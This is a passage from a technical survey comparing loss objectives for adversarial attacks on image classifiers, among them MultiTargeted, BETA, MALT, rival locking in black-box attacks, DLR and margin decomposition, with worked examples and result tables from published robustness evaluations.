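However, the smallest lead over any rival is lowest at a point where the lead over one particular rival is also lowest, so an attacker who minimises each lead separately and keeps the best result is certain to find that point. Gowal and colleagues use this idea to prove that MultiTargeted finds the best possible attack on a linear classifier with K classes in K − 1 runs, one per rival. In the digit recogniser where "5" was within the budget and "8" was not, the run targeting "5" would succeed.

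The theorem assumes that each run takes enough steps to finish. It requires the classifier to be linear only within the budget around the input.

### What happens in deep networks

Gowal and colleagues concede that they can't prove the same for deep networks in general. They argue that the linear result still applies if the set of logits the attacker can produce within the budget is convex. If the set isn't convex, either method can be better, and they construct a pair of examples in which a slight shift of the input changes which method is better.

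Even the convex case needs a stronger assumption than the one stated. Suppose one feature controls a single score difference that rises and falls several times within the budget. The difference's possible values form an interval, which is convex, but a gradient search can still stop at a local minimum that is not the lowest. The theorem holds when the network is linear within the budget.

Gowal and colleagues expected MultiTargeted to do well on networks trained to resist attacks, because these networks are often close to linear near their training examples. They tested it against ordinary PGD, which used the same objective for every start. They tuned PGD separately for each model and gave both attacks the same number of gradient steps. The table gives robust accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

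| Network | Ordinary PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained by Mądry and colleagues | 88.21% | 88.43% |
| CIFAR-10, trained by Mądry and colleagues | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with a method called TRADES | 53.70% | 53.07% |

The results on CIFAR-10 fit the dead-end explanation. Ordinary PGD stopped improving as the number of starts grew, and MultiTargeted with one start per rival beat ordinary PGD with hundreds of starts. On MNIST, however, ordinary PGD was slightly stronger. Gowal and colleagues compared the gradients at many points near each image and found that the MNIST network was far from linear. They suggest that on such a network, the attacker gains more from many starts with one objective than from dividing the starts among rivals.

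The choice of attack also changed a comparison between two defences on ImageNet. A network with extra layers for removing noise looked more robust than the standard version under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted.

*Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) provides direct evidence of dead ends by recording which rival class each attack pursued. It compares APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with a method that explores more widely by combining each gradient with earlier directions. Both lowered the top class's lead over its strongest rival. On CIFAR-10, the pursued rival changed at least once for only 1.36% of inputs under APGD, compared with 42.47% under the other method.

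The more varied search succeeded on an extra 0.68% of images where APGD failed. On 96.14% of these, the two attacks ended on different rival classes. When both attacks succeeded, they ended on different rivals only about 6% of the time. For most images, the attacker can therefore succeed by pursuing the first rival it chooses, but for a small group it has to try another.

Gao and colleagues found larger gains when they ran a separate attack on each rival class. Each run had 20 steps, and the table gives the success rates. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

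| Objective | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 48.27% | 73.60% | 41.89% | 78.78% |
| Difference from strongest rival | 49.13% | 74.55% | 45.08% | 81.19% |
| Difference from each rival in turn | 51.36% | 76.52% | 47.56% | 82.97% |

This comparison favours the last row, because attacking each rival class separately takes nine runs per image on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, while the other objectives get one. Some of the gain may come from the extra runs. Gowal and colleagues gave both approaches equal computation and found a gap of about half a percentage point on CIFAR-10.

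### A guarantee for any classifier

The guarantee that Robey and colleagues prove for the score difference doesn't require linear scores. Their Proposition 1 considers every combination of a rival j and an allowed change δ, and looks for the one that maximises

f_j(x + δ) − f_top(x + δ)

A label change is possible exactly when this maximum is above zero. The attacker can find the best δ for each rival separately and then compare the results, because the order of the two searches does not affect the maximum.

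The proposition assumes that the attacker solves each of these problems exactly. Gradient steps can't guarantee this for a deep network, because even the score difference from a single rival can have several local minima. Gowal and colleagues prove that the search succeeds when the scores are linear. Robey and colleagues allow any scores but assume that the search succeeds, so neither result guarantees that a practical attack on a deep network will find a label change.

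Separate runs give the attacker smoother problems to solve and keep the search from missing a reachable rival. The proposition does not show that they are better than pursuing the strongest rival, because an exact search for the smallest lead would give the same answer.

Robey and colleagues turned the proposition into an attack called BETA, short for "best targeted attack". It keeps one altered copy of the input for each rival class. At every step, it moves each copy in the direction that raises its rival's score relative to the top class's, then brings the copy back within the budget. At the end, it picks the copy whose rival scores highest relative to the top class. In the three-class example where the cross-entropy attack leaves the correct label unchanged, BETA finds the diagonal step that changes it.

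They compared BETA with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks by Croce and Hein that has become the standard test for robust image classifiers. BETA took 30 steps per rival from a single start, while AutoAttack ran for 100 steps with five restarts. On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models then available, robust accuracy was 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher under BETA than under AutoAttack, a difference of 3 to 17 of the 10,000 test images. BETA was also 5.11 times faster on average.

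The comparison also included a targeted form of APGD, one of AutoAttack's four components, which attacks one rival at a time as BETA does. With the same 30 steps and single start as BETA, it matched BETA on one model and did slightly better on the other eight, by at most 0.13 points. This makes it harder to credit BETA itself, but it shows that attacking the rivals separately can be nearly as effective as using the full ensemble. Robey and colleagues didn't include an attack on the strongest rival, so the comparison doesn't show how much separating the rivals helps.

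### Choosing which rivals to attack

An attacker who tries every rival needs K − 1 runs for K classes, which means nine for CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet. The number of runs also matters to developers who use attacks in training, because they have to attack each image many times. Robey and colleagues report that training with BETA takes much longer than training with PGD.

The simplest way to save time is to attack only the rivals with the highest scores. Gowal and colleagues found that attacking two rivals was enough for MultiTargeted to beat ordinary PGD on all three of their ImageNet networks and on three of four CIFAR-10 networks. Gao and colleagues attack the three highest-scoring rivals in order and stop as soon as the label changes. On CIFAR-100, this kept 99.5% of the success of attacking all 99 rivals and took 3% of the time. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it kept about 99% of the success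 in a third of the time.

The remaining failures may involve rivals that score poorly but are close in the sense that matters to the attacker. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, choose targets with DeepFool's nearest-boundary rule, which divides each rival's score gap by the length of the gradient difference. For linear scores, they prove that the rival with the smallest result needs the smallest L2 change. (The printed formula omits the absolute value of the gap, without which it would select the most distant boundary.)

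DeepFool recalculates the distances as it moves, whereas MALT calculates them only once, at the original image. MALT takes the 100 rivals with the highest scores, ranks them by estimated distance and runs targeted APGD against the nearest nine. This works only if the ranking stays roughly the same throughout the attack. Melamed and colleagues support that assumption with a proof for a simple two-layer network and measurements on large ones. Gradients changed very little when the researchers moved an image in a random direction within the budget, but more when they moved it in the direction of an attack.

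AutoAttack failed to get two ImageNet images misclassified, but MALT succeeded by attacking the rival classes with the 18th and 52nd highest scores. AutoAttack had tried only the top nine rivals. Melamed and colleagues also tried ranking all 1,000 classes instead of the top 100, which brought no further improvement on the network they tested.

MALT succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did, and on only a few more. On five ImageNet networks, it reduced the measured robust accuracy by 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points compared with AutoAttack, or one to three images out of 5,000. On four CIFAR-100 networks, the reduction was between zero and 0.07 points.

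MALT was about five times faster than AutoAttack on ImageNet and 3.5 times faster on CIFAR-100 because it omits AutoAttack's components other than targeted APGD. In the worst case, MALT evaluates the network or its gradient 1,900 times per image, compared with 9,727 times for AutoAttack. Targeted APGD against the nine highest-scoring rivals would need 1,800, so MALT's ranking of rivals adds about 6% more evaluations and yields a few more successes.

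A different ranking might find a few more. The lemma measures L2 changes, but Melamed and colleagues tested under L∞ budgets, which require a different distance estimate.

### Locking onto a rival when only the scores are visible

An attacker who can't compute gradients has a different problem, the class drift that Tariolle and Yger describe. In their proposed remedy, opportunistic target selection, the attacker starts by lowering the true class's probability as usual. After a few rounds, the attacker picks the rival class with the highest probability and tries to raise that probability until the label changes or the queries run out.

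Tariolle and Yger tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs and five standard networks. They used SimBA and Square Attack, which changes random square patches. For Square Attack, they replaced the usual score difference with cross-entropy so that the unlocked version would not depend on which rival class was ahead. The table gives the success rates within 10,000 rounds.

| Network | SimBA | SimBA, locked | Square Attack | Square Attack, locked |
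|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77% | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 85% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 84% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 43% | 70% | 81% | 94% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46% | 52% | 100% | 100% |

The gain was largest on ResNet-50, where SimBA's success rate rose from 43% to 70%. Tariolle and Yger also ran each attack with the target that the unlocked version had eventually reached, which a real attacker couldn't know in advance. On ResNet-50, the success rates with this target were 70% for SimBA and 95% for Square Attack, so locking onto the current leader worked almost as well. The locked rival often differed from the class the unlocked attack reached, which suggests that several targets are good enough.

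Locking didn't help a third attack, Bandits, which uses its queries to estimate the gradient. Its success rate across the five networks was 37% without locking and 34% with it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Tariolle and Yger conclude that the estimated gradient already gives the attack enough direction.

The choice of rival matters a great deal, and the timing of the switch much less. With a randomly chosen rival on ResNet-50, SimBA succeeded on 14% of images and Square Attack on 53%, both well below the unlocked versions. Switching after 5 rounds rather than 500 made no significant difference, and locking onto the original image's runner-up before the attack began was nearly as good. In a test with 15,000 rounds, locking before the attack gave SimBA a 79% success rate, compared with 80% for the usual method. Square Attack reached 96% with either method and 99% when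 it switched after five rounds, a difference of three images.

### Locking compared with the score difference

Tariolle and Yger regard a locked rival as a substitute for the score difference. On ResNet-50, with up to 15,000 rounds, Square Attack had these success rates:

| Objective | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 85.0% |
| Cross-entropy with a locked rival | 98.0% |
| Difference from the strongest rival | 98.7% |
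| Difference with a locked rival | 98.7% |

The gradient of the locked objective helps to explain why the two methods do equally well. If t is the target, the gradient of its log-probability is

∇ ln p_t = ∇z_t − Σᵢ pᵢ ∇zᵢ

where the sum runs over all classes. At the start of an attack, the true class often has nearly all the probability, so the sum is close to ∇z_top. Raising the target's probability then has almost the same effect as lowering the score difference between the true class and the target.

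The two objectives differ more as other rivals gain probability, because the sum then pushes those rivals down as well. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, argue that aiming at one class fixes cross-entropy's lack of focus but makes it harder to explore other directions. This is a risk for an attacker who locks onto the wrong rival early. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with APGD, the attacker rarely changed rivals and succeeded on fewer images than a search that changed them more often. Random search with cross-entropy has the opposite problem on ImageNet, where it can drift among 999 rivals.

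According to Tariolle and Yger, the score difference can't simply replace locking, because it requires the logits at every round. But an attacker who sees the probabilities can calculate the difference between two classes' logits from the ratio of their probabilities. SimBA could use this difference by keeping only changes that reduce the top class's lead. Tariolle and Yger didn't test this version of SimBA, so it isn't clear that it needs a locked rival to get the improvement on ResNet-50.

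Locking onto one rival class brought no significant gain on two adversarially trained ImageNet networks. Across the unlocked, locked and known-target versions, SimBA succeeded on 22% to 28% of 50 images, and Square Attack on 56% to 70%. On the robust ResNet-50, most images either changed label within 100 rounds or kept it until the queries ran out. Only nine or ten changed label after 100 rounds, and a better direction could have saved queries on those.

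Tariolle and Yger describe the images that never changed label as infeasible, but a failed random search doesn't prove that no label change exists. The gradient attacks of Gowal and colleagues and of Melamed and colleagues did improve results on adversarially trained networks, and they tried several rivals per image, whereas a locked attack tries only one. Tariolle and Yger suggest that a future version could release the lock when the chosen rival falls behind.

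## Does a score difference fail where plain descent fails?

Han and Rubinstein, who propose a ratio method, briefly reject the score difference because it has "the same flaws" as plain descent. They argue that the top score, the rival's score and the difference between them can all fall while the top class stays ahead. Yet Carlini and Wagner found that attacks on logit differences always succeeded. Both can be right, because Han and Rubinstein attacked Gaussian-kernel scores, which level off far from the training data, and logits need not level off there.

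No proof or experiment supports the remark, which only describes something that can happen. The same thing can happen with a ratio. If the two highest scores fall from 4 and 1 to 3 and 0.9, their ratio falls from 4 to about 3.3, but the label stays the same. The important question is whether an attacker who keeps following the gradient eventually reaches the decision boundary.

### Two Gaussian scores on a line

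Suppose that inputs are points on a line and that only two of a classifier's many classes have high enough scores to matter:

f₁ = exp(−γx²), f₂ = exp(−γ(x − 4)²)

The scores tie at x = 2, and class 1 leads everywhere to the left of that point. The attacker starts at x = −1 and has to move 3 to the right.

Plain descent moves left at every γ, because f₁ peaks at 0 and the attacker starts on its left-hand slope. Moving left also takes the input away from class 2, so both scores shrink towards zero and the label never changes. (From a start between 0 and 2, plain descent would move right and succeed.)

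Lowering f₁ − f₂ adds a pull towards class 2. At the start, f₁ has a slope of 2γe^(−γ) and f₂ has a slope of 10γe^(−25γ). The attacker moves right if the second slope is larger, which requires

γ < ln 5 / 24 ≈ 0.067

At γ = 0.05 the slopes of f₁ and f₂ are 0.095 and 0.143, so the attacker moves right, and the difference keeps falling until the label changes at x = 2. The top score first rises from 0.95 to 1 and then falls, whereas plain descent would never raise it. At γ = 1 the slope of f₁ is about five billion times that of f₂, so the attacker moves left. By x = −3 the difference has dropped from 0.37 to 0.0001, but it never reaches zero.

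The remark therefore holds at γ = 1 and fails at γ = 0.05. The value of γ at which the direction switches also follows from Han and Rubinstein's formula for two-class machines, because f₁ − f₂ is exactly the score of a two-class machine with one support vector on each side. Descending the difference can fail as plain descent does with two classes, because a distant rival may have too little influence on the gradient. But the difference does include the rival's score, which plain descent leaves out when each class has a separate scorer.

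The best evidence for the remark also comes from this connection. In Han and Rubinstein's two-class tests, lowering the machine's score was the same as lowering a score difference, but at γ = 0.5 it turned only 1.5% of "1"s into "2"s.

A better choice of step length wouldn't make the attack succeed at γ = 1. DeepFool would divide the gap of 0.37 by its slope of 0.74 and predict a tie 0.5 to the left, at −1.5. The gap there is still 0.11, so DeepFool would predict a tie another 0.33 to the left, and so on without end. Random restarts would help on a line, because with a budget just over 3, about a third of random starts land to the right of 0, where the attack succeeds. But in an image with hundreds of pixels, a random change hardly ever points towards a particular support vector.

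### Why the ratio moves the right way

Dividing one score by the other gives

f₁ / f₂ = exp(8γ(2 − x))

The logarithm of this ratio is 8γ(2 − x), a straight line that slopes down to the right, so lowering the ratio again works at every γ and from every starting point. The same is true with more features. If the two scores are centred on c₁ and c₂, the logarithm of their ratio is

γ(‖x − c₂‖² − ‖x − c₁‖²)

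The ‖x‖² terms cancel, which leaves a linear function, and lowering it moves the input parallel to the line from c₁ to c₂.

The ratio's gradient can be too large for a fixed step size, though. At γ = 1 the ratio starts at about 26 billion and its slope is about −210 billion, compared with −8 at the boundary. With a step size of 0.01, the first step would move the input about two billion units past the boundary, where a computer would round both scores to zero. The attacker has to either normalise the step, as Han and Rubinstein do by limiting the largest change to any one feature, or lower the logarithm of the ratio instead.

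The table compares these objectives at the starting point. The attacker moves left, away from the boundary, if the slope is positive, and right if it is negative.

| Quantity lowered | Slope at γ = 0.05 | Slope at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.095 | 0.74 |
| f₁ − f₂ | −0.048 | 0.74 |
| f₁ / f₂ | −1.3 | −2.1 × 10¹¹ |
| ln f₁ − ln f₂ | −0.4 | −8 |
| (f₁ − f₂) / (f₁ + f₂) | −0.14 | −6.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| −f₂ | −0.14 | −1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

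The fifth row also uses a difference, but between the scores' shares of the total. Converting the scores to shares is enough to reverse the attacker's direction at γ = 1, although the slope is then tiny. Carlini and Wagner's attacks on probability differences had a similar problem with small gradients. In the last row, the attacker ignores class 1 and raises the rival's score, which also works in this example.

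### A ratio is a difference on another scale

For any two positive scores,

ln(f_top / f_j) = ln f_top − ln f_j

and the gradients are related by

∇(f_top / f_j) = (f_top / f_j) ∇(ln f_top − ln f_j)

The factor in front is positive, so the attacker moves in the same direction whether it lowers the ratio or the difference between the logarithms. With softmax probabilities, this difference is the logit difference. Xie and colleagues point out that the strongest rival's logit minus the true class's is the sum of two cross-entropy objectives, one that raises the rival's log-probability and one that lowers the true class's.

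Han and Rubinstein rejected subtracting raw kernel scores, while Carlini and Wagner recommended subtracting logits, which is equivalent to dividing probabilities. The two groups therefore disagree more about the scale on which to compare scores than about whether to subtract or divide.

Replacing the two Gaussian scores with their logarithms, −γx² and −γ(x − 4)², leaves every input's label unchanged. Plain descent still fails at every γ, because moving left lowers both new scores. But lowering the difference between the new scores succeeds at every γ, including those where lowering the original difference moved the attacker away from the boundary.

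The scale also affects what a developer can prove. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, showed that rival j can't overtake the top class unless the input moves by at least

min( R, (f_top(x) − f_j(x)) / max ‖∇f_top(y) − ∇f_j(y)‖ )

where the maximum runs over all points y within a distance R of x, and the developer can choose the R that gives the largest result. At γ = 1 in the example, the original scores give a guarantee of 0.43, although the boundary is 3 away. With the logarithms, the gap is 24 and the slope is 8 everywhere, so the guarantee is exactly 3. Hein and Andriushchenko note that the bound is exact for linear scores, and taking logarithms makes this score difference linear.

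Attacks that minimize a logit difference can also fail, because the difference can fall for a while and then get stuck above zero, as in the dead ends that Gowal and colleagues describe. But the failure in the remark happens only when the scores flatten out together, and logits don't inherently do that. Carlini and Wagner observed the target's logit rising steadily, which gives the attacker a useful slope from the start.

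### A small constant can undo the ratio's advantage

The two-Gaussian example flatters the ratio, because each score falls all the way to zero. Real SVM scores include a constant b, and adding the same positive constant to both scores makes the ratio behave more like the difference. The attacker then moves right only if

(f₁ + b) f₂′ > (f₂ + b) f₁′

where f₁′ and f₂′ are the slopes. At γ = 1, a constant of one ten-billionth is enough to reverse the inequality. Both scores are still positive, but lowering their ratio now sends the attacker left, just as lowering their difference does.

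The example therefore can't fully explain why the ratio method changed every label it attacked on the MNIST machines with γ = 0.5. Those machines combined many support vectors, and each scorer subtracted the influence of the other classes, so lowering the top score may already have moved the input partly towards a rival class. The ratio would then have added weight to the rival's gradient, and a lot of weight if the rival's score was only slightly above zero. In that case the attack mostly raised the rival's score, and a simpler attack that did only this might have worked as well.

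Raising only the rival's score can also fail, because the top score may rise faster. But in the two-Gaussian example, this method moves right at every γ, whatever constants the developer adds.

### What the tests on kernel machines leave open

Han and Rubinstein don't report a multiclass run with the score difference, so we can't tell from their results how much of the benefit comes from including a rival class and how much comes from dividing by its score.

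Melis and colleagues successfully used the score difference against one-vs-all Gaussian machines, whose scores they describe as decreasing with distance from the training data. The remark assumes this same condition. However, γ was low in their tests, so the kernels may well have been smooth enough for the rival class to influence the gradient.

Hein and Andriushchenko also attacked Gaussian-kernel classifiers through score differences. They trained the scores for all ten MNIST digits together, using cross-entropy. Their attack uses a linear estimate like DeepFool's while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1, then finds a point on the decision boundary by binary search. They based γ on the average distance between a training image and its 40 nearest neighbours. At that distance, a training image kept between 2% and 61% of its full influence, depending on the setting, so these kernels were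 probably smooth too. They used the attack to measure how large a change each classifier could withstand, and didn't compare it with plain descent or a ratio.

The broadest recent study, *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), doesn't fill the gap. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues attacked several kinds of kernel classifier and found that narrower kernels (higher γ) had higher robust accuracy. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, one Gaussian-kernel classifier had 73.4% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 40/255, compared with 28.0% for a convolutional network trained to resist attacks.

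All of Yadav and colleagues' attacks on image classifiers raised cross-entropy. The gradient of cross-entropy is a weighted sum of score differences, so in the two-Gaussian example it would also send the attacker left at γ = 1. They checked for misleading gradients with SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs, and found a problem only in one family of approximate kernel classifiers. But SPSA also raised cross-entropy, so even an accurate gradient estimate could point away from the boundary. Some of the robustness they measured on narrow kernels could therefore come from the choice of objective.

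A fairly small experiment could settle the dispute for kernel machines. A researcher would retrain Han and Rubinstein's one-vs-all MNIST machines with γ = 0.5 and attack the same images with four objectives: the top score, the top score minus the strongest rival's, the ratio of the two, and the rival's score alone. Every attack would have 30 steps and the same limit on the largest pixel change per step. If the remark is right, the difference should change about as few labels as plain descent, which changed roughly 24%. If the difference comes close to the ratio's 100%, the gain came from including the rival's score, and dividing by it added little.

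Recording the two highest scores at every step would show how many failures came from scores that fell together. Repeating the attacks at lower values of γ would show whether the difference works over some range where plain descent doesn't, as in the example. Attacks on the USPS machine would test a weakness of the ratio instead. The machine's negative second-highest scores hampered the ratio but wouldn't hamper a difference, so the difference could do better on USPS even if it did worse on MNIST.

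## Does the scale of the scores decide whether an attack works?

Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 doesn't change the label of any input. It also doesn't hinder an attack that lowers the logit difference, since the gradient becomes 1,000 times longer but points the same way. However, an attack that raises cross-entropy may no longer work at all.

### How a large scale removes the gradient

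The gradient of cross-entropy is a sum over the score differences, each weighted by a rival's probability. If a factor α multiplies the logits, it becomes

∇CE = α Σⱼ pⱼ ∇(zⱼ − z_top)

where the z's are the original logits and the probabilities come from the multiplied ones. As α grows, the rivals' probabilities shrink exponentially, much faster than α can make up for. In the digit recogniser, where "3" has a logit of 2.0 and "8" has 1.4, the attacker's push towards "8" changes as follows:

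| Factor α | Lead of "3" over "8" | Weight on the push towards "8" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 60 | 9 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| 1,000 | 600 | 3 × 10⁻²⁵⁸ |

In exact arithmetic, even the last row would be harmless to PGD under an L∞ budget, because PGD then uses only the sign of each gradient component. But networks usually compute in single precision (32 bits per number), and Croce and Hein point out that this format can't represent powers of two much below 2⁻¹²⁷. Once the top class's score leads the others by more than about 90, the computer rounds the other classes' probabilities to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, so it gives the attacker no direction to move in.

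Rounding weakens the attack well before that. The computer calculates the weight on lowering the top logit as one minus the top probability. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, put the largest rounding error at 2⁻¹⁰ for 16-bit numbers, 2⁻²³ for 32-bit and 2⁻⁵² for 64-bit. With two classes, the weight falls below these values when the top logit leads the other by more than about 7, 16 and 36, respectively. At slightly larger leads, the top probability rounds to exactly one, the weight becomes zero, and the attack stops lowering the top logit. It still raises the rival's logit until the rival's probability also rounds to zero.

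The scale also affects the direction of the attack, even without rounding. At the original scale, cross-entropy pushes towards "8" almost seven times as hard as towards "5". Multiplying the logits by 10 raises that ratio to about 180 million, and dividing them by 1,000 makes the two pushes nearly equal. So a large scale makes cross-entropy behave like the difference from the strongest rival, until rounding removes the gradient, while a small scale spreads the attack almost evenly over all the rivals.

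### One network at four scales

Croce and Hein tested the effect of scale on a CIFAR-10 network trained by Atzmon and colleagues. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, which does not change the classifier's decisions, and ran 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy at each scale, using 1,000 test images and an L∞ budget of 0.031. With the original logits, almost every component of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits restored the gradient and gave a much more accurate measure of robustness.

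They also tested the network on the full test set, where it labels 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. With cross-entropy as the loss, robust accuracy was 78.94% for PGD at three step sizes, for PGD with momentum at the same three, and for APGD. This would be expected if most images had no gradient, since the step size doesn't matter when there is no direction to step in. When PGD with momentum lowered the logit difference instead, robust accuracy fell to 40.21%.

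### Small gradients and small steps

A nonzero gradient can also be too small to be useful. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen of the published defences they re-examined. One of these, by Hu and colleagues, tries to detect altered images. It rejects an image if random noise changes the network's output too much, or if the defender needs too many gradient steps to change the image's label.

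The original evaluation of this defence reported that, at a budget of 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with the logit difference. Tramèr and colleagues found this gap suspicious, because success rates with the two objectives usually differ by a few percentage points at most. They read the code and found that it ran PGD without taking the sign of the gradient or normalising its length.

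If an attack uses the gradient itself rather than its sign, the length of each step depends on the length of the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues report that the cross-entropy gradient often has a length of 10⁻⁵ or less when a network is confident, but can reach 1 when the top two classes are almost tied. The gradient of the logit difference tends to vary by no more than a factor of ten. With a gradient of 10⁻⁵ and a step size of 0.01, even 1,000 steps would move an image by at most a thousandth of the budget.

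The gap between 8.5% and 32% is therefore poor evidence that the logit difference gives a better direction. It mainly shows that only one of the two objectives produced usable steps. Hu and colleagues told the team that they had left out the sign deliberately. The omission probably weakened their defence too, because the detector measures distance to the decision boundary by counting gradient steps, and without the sign that count also depends on the network's confidence.

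### When dividing the logits isn't enough

Another of the thirteen defences replaces the cross-entropy training loss with one that pulls each image's internal features towards a fixed centre for its class. Each class's logit is the negative of the distance from the image's features to that class's centre. Tramèr and colleagues found that the highest logit was usually near 0 and all the others near −200. With a gap that large, the probabilities of all the other classes round to zero in single precision.

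Scale seems to be only part of the problem, because dividing the logits by a large constant reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 24% to 18%. The near-tie between the rivals' logits may explain the rest. When the nine rivals have almost equal logits, cross-entropy gives them almost equal weights at any scale, so the attacker pushes towards nine centres at once. When Tramèr and colleagues instead moved the features towards one rival's centre at a time, accuracy fell below 0.5%.

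They left it as an exercise to find out whether PGD on the logit difference would also work, and Croce and Hein's results supply an answer. On a network trained with the same method, PGD with a step size of a quarter of the budget left 85.73% accuracy with cross-entropy and 0.54% with the logit difference. (The two teams' figures for cross-entropy are far apart, so they probably used different trained networks or settings.)

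Numerical trouble can also come from how a developer builds the scores. A third defence combined several networks through output codes. Its code applied a sigmoid to each network's output, took the logarithm, and fed the result into a softmax. The cross-entropy loss then took another logarithm. The defence reportedly kept nearly 40% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image uniformly grey. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign that the gradients were broken. They removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and switched to the logit difference, which cut accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from a reported 57% to below 20%. Targeting each rival class in turn, with five random starts for each, brought it below 5%. Because they changed the numerics and the objective together, the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

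### An objective that ignores scale

Croce and Hein designed an objective that no rescaling can affect, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the true class's logit, the maximum runs over the other classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The attacker raises DLR, which lies between −1 and 0 while the label is correct and becomes positive once it is wrong.

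The digit recogniser's three highest logits are 2.0, 1.4 and −0.5, so DLR is −0.6/2.5 = −0.24. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 gives −600/2,500, which is still −0.24. Adding 5 to every logit also leaves DLR unchanged, because the numerator and denominator are both differences between logits.

The formula needs at least three classes. With two, the numerator and denominator would be the same difference, so their ratio would always be one. The targeted version has a similar problem. Its numerator is the true class's logit minus the target's, so if the target ranked third, the denominator would equal the numerator and the objective would be constant. Croce and Hein therefore replace z₍₃₎ with the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits, which requires at least four classes.

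While the label is correct, DLR can be rewritten as

DLR = −1 + (z₍₂₎ − z₍₃₎) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Raising it is therefore equivalent to subtracting the third-highest score from the top two and then lowering Han and Rubinstein's score ratio. The subtraction keeps both scores positive, which avoids the failures that negative scores caused on USPS. As in the ratio method, the rival's gradient gets more weight than the top class's, here by a factor of 2.5/1.9, or about 1.3.

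DLR also pushes the third class down, which doesn't help change the label. In the example, almost a quarter of the downward push goes to "5" instead of "3". This may be why DLR did worse than the plain logit difference on the network trained by Atzmon and colleagues. PGD with DLR left at least 44.45% accuracy, compared with 40.21% for the logit difference.

PGD under an L∞ budget doesn't depend on the length of the gradient, so DLR's invariance to rescaling gives it no advantage over the logit difference unless the scale is extreme enough to cause rounding problems. Where DLR does better, the reason is probably the direction of its gradient. The direction matters most when one of the two scores in a difference is much more sensitive to the input than the other.

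### When one score drowns out the other

One logit can be far more sensitive to the input than another, which produces what Ma and colleagues call imbalanced gradients. An attacker who follows the logit difference combines two gradients, one for lowering the top logit and one for raising the rival's. If the first is much larger and the two conflict at many pixels, the attacker ends up lowering only the top score, as in plain descent. Dividing all the logits by a constant doesn't help, because it shrinks both gradients by the same factor.

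Ma and colleagues measure the imbalance only at pixels where the two pushes conflict. They group these pixels by which push is stronger, add up the size of the combined gradient in each group, and divide the larger total by the smaller. Some networks trained to resist attacks had much higher ratios than an ordinary network. The ratio is a warning sign and doesn't measure robustness, partly because it can change during an attack.

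They then ran 20 steps of PGD on five defended CIFAR-10 networks, using either the full logit difference or one of its two terms. On a network with standard adversarial training, the full difference worked better than either term, as expected. On the four networks with more imbalance, raising the rival's logit alone worked better than lowering the full difference. Cross-entropy did about as well as lowering the top logit alone, so the top logit was dominating both cross-entropy and the full difference.

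The remedy is a two-stage attack called margin decomposition. For the first 20 of 100 steps, the attacker either raises the strongest rival's logit or lowers the top logit, switching with each new random start. For the remaining 80 steps, the attacker lowers the difference between the top logit and the strongest rival's. The table gives robust accuracy on the four networks, named by their training methods.

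| Training method | Cross-entropy | Logit difference | DLR | Two-stage attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 73.12% | 52.87% | 45.07% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 69.56% | 51.82% | 42.16% |
| Bilateral | 61.20% | 61.50% | 46.36% | 39.39% |
| Sensible | 60.61% | 60.68% | 50.54% | 39.91% |

On the network with standard adversarial training, the two-stage attack achieved 44.70%, only slightly lower than the best competing result of 45.32%. Ma and colleagues tested 17 defences and counted six as susceptible, meaning that the two-stage attack beat the best other single attack by more than two percentage points.

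The formula for DLR may explain why it did so much better than the plain difference on these four networks. If the rivals' logits are almost tied, z₍₂₎ − z₍₃₎ is close to zero, and so is the weight DLR puts on lowering the top logit, which dominates the plain difference. With logits of 2.0, 0.1 and 0, the weights are −0.025 on the top class, 0.5 on the strongest rival and −0.475 on the third class.

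Some of the two-stage attack's advantage comes from larger steps. It starts with steps of twice the budget, whereas the PGD baseline used steps of a tenth of it. Croce and Hein tried both step sizes on the adversarial-interpolation network. The larger steps reduced robust accuracy from 67.00% to 57.87% with the logit difference and from 59.16% to 46.72% with DLR. The DLR result is close to the two-stage attack's 45.07%. They suspect that such defences make the objective hard to follow, and that very large steps work because they turn the attack into a kind of informed random search. The 20-step comparison by Ma and colleagues is better evidence for imbalance, because they kept the step size fixed and changed only the objective.

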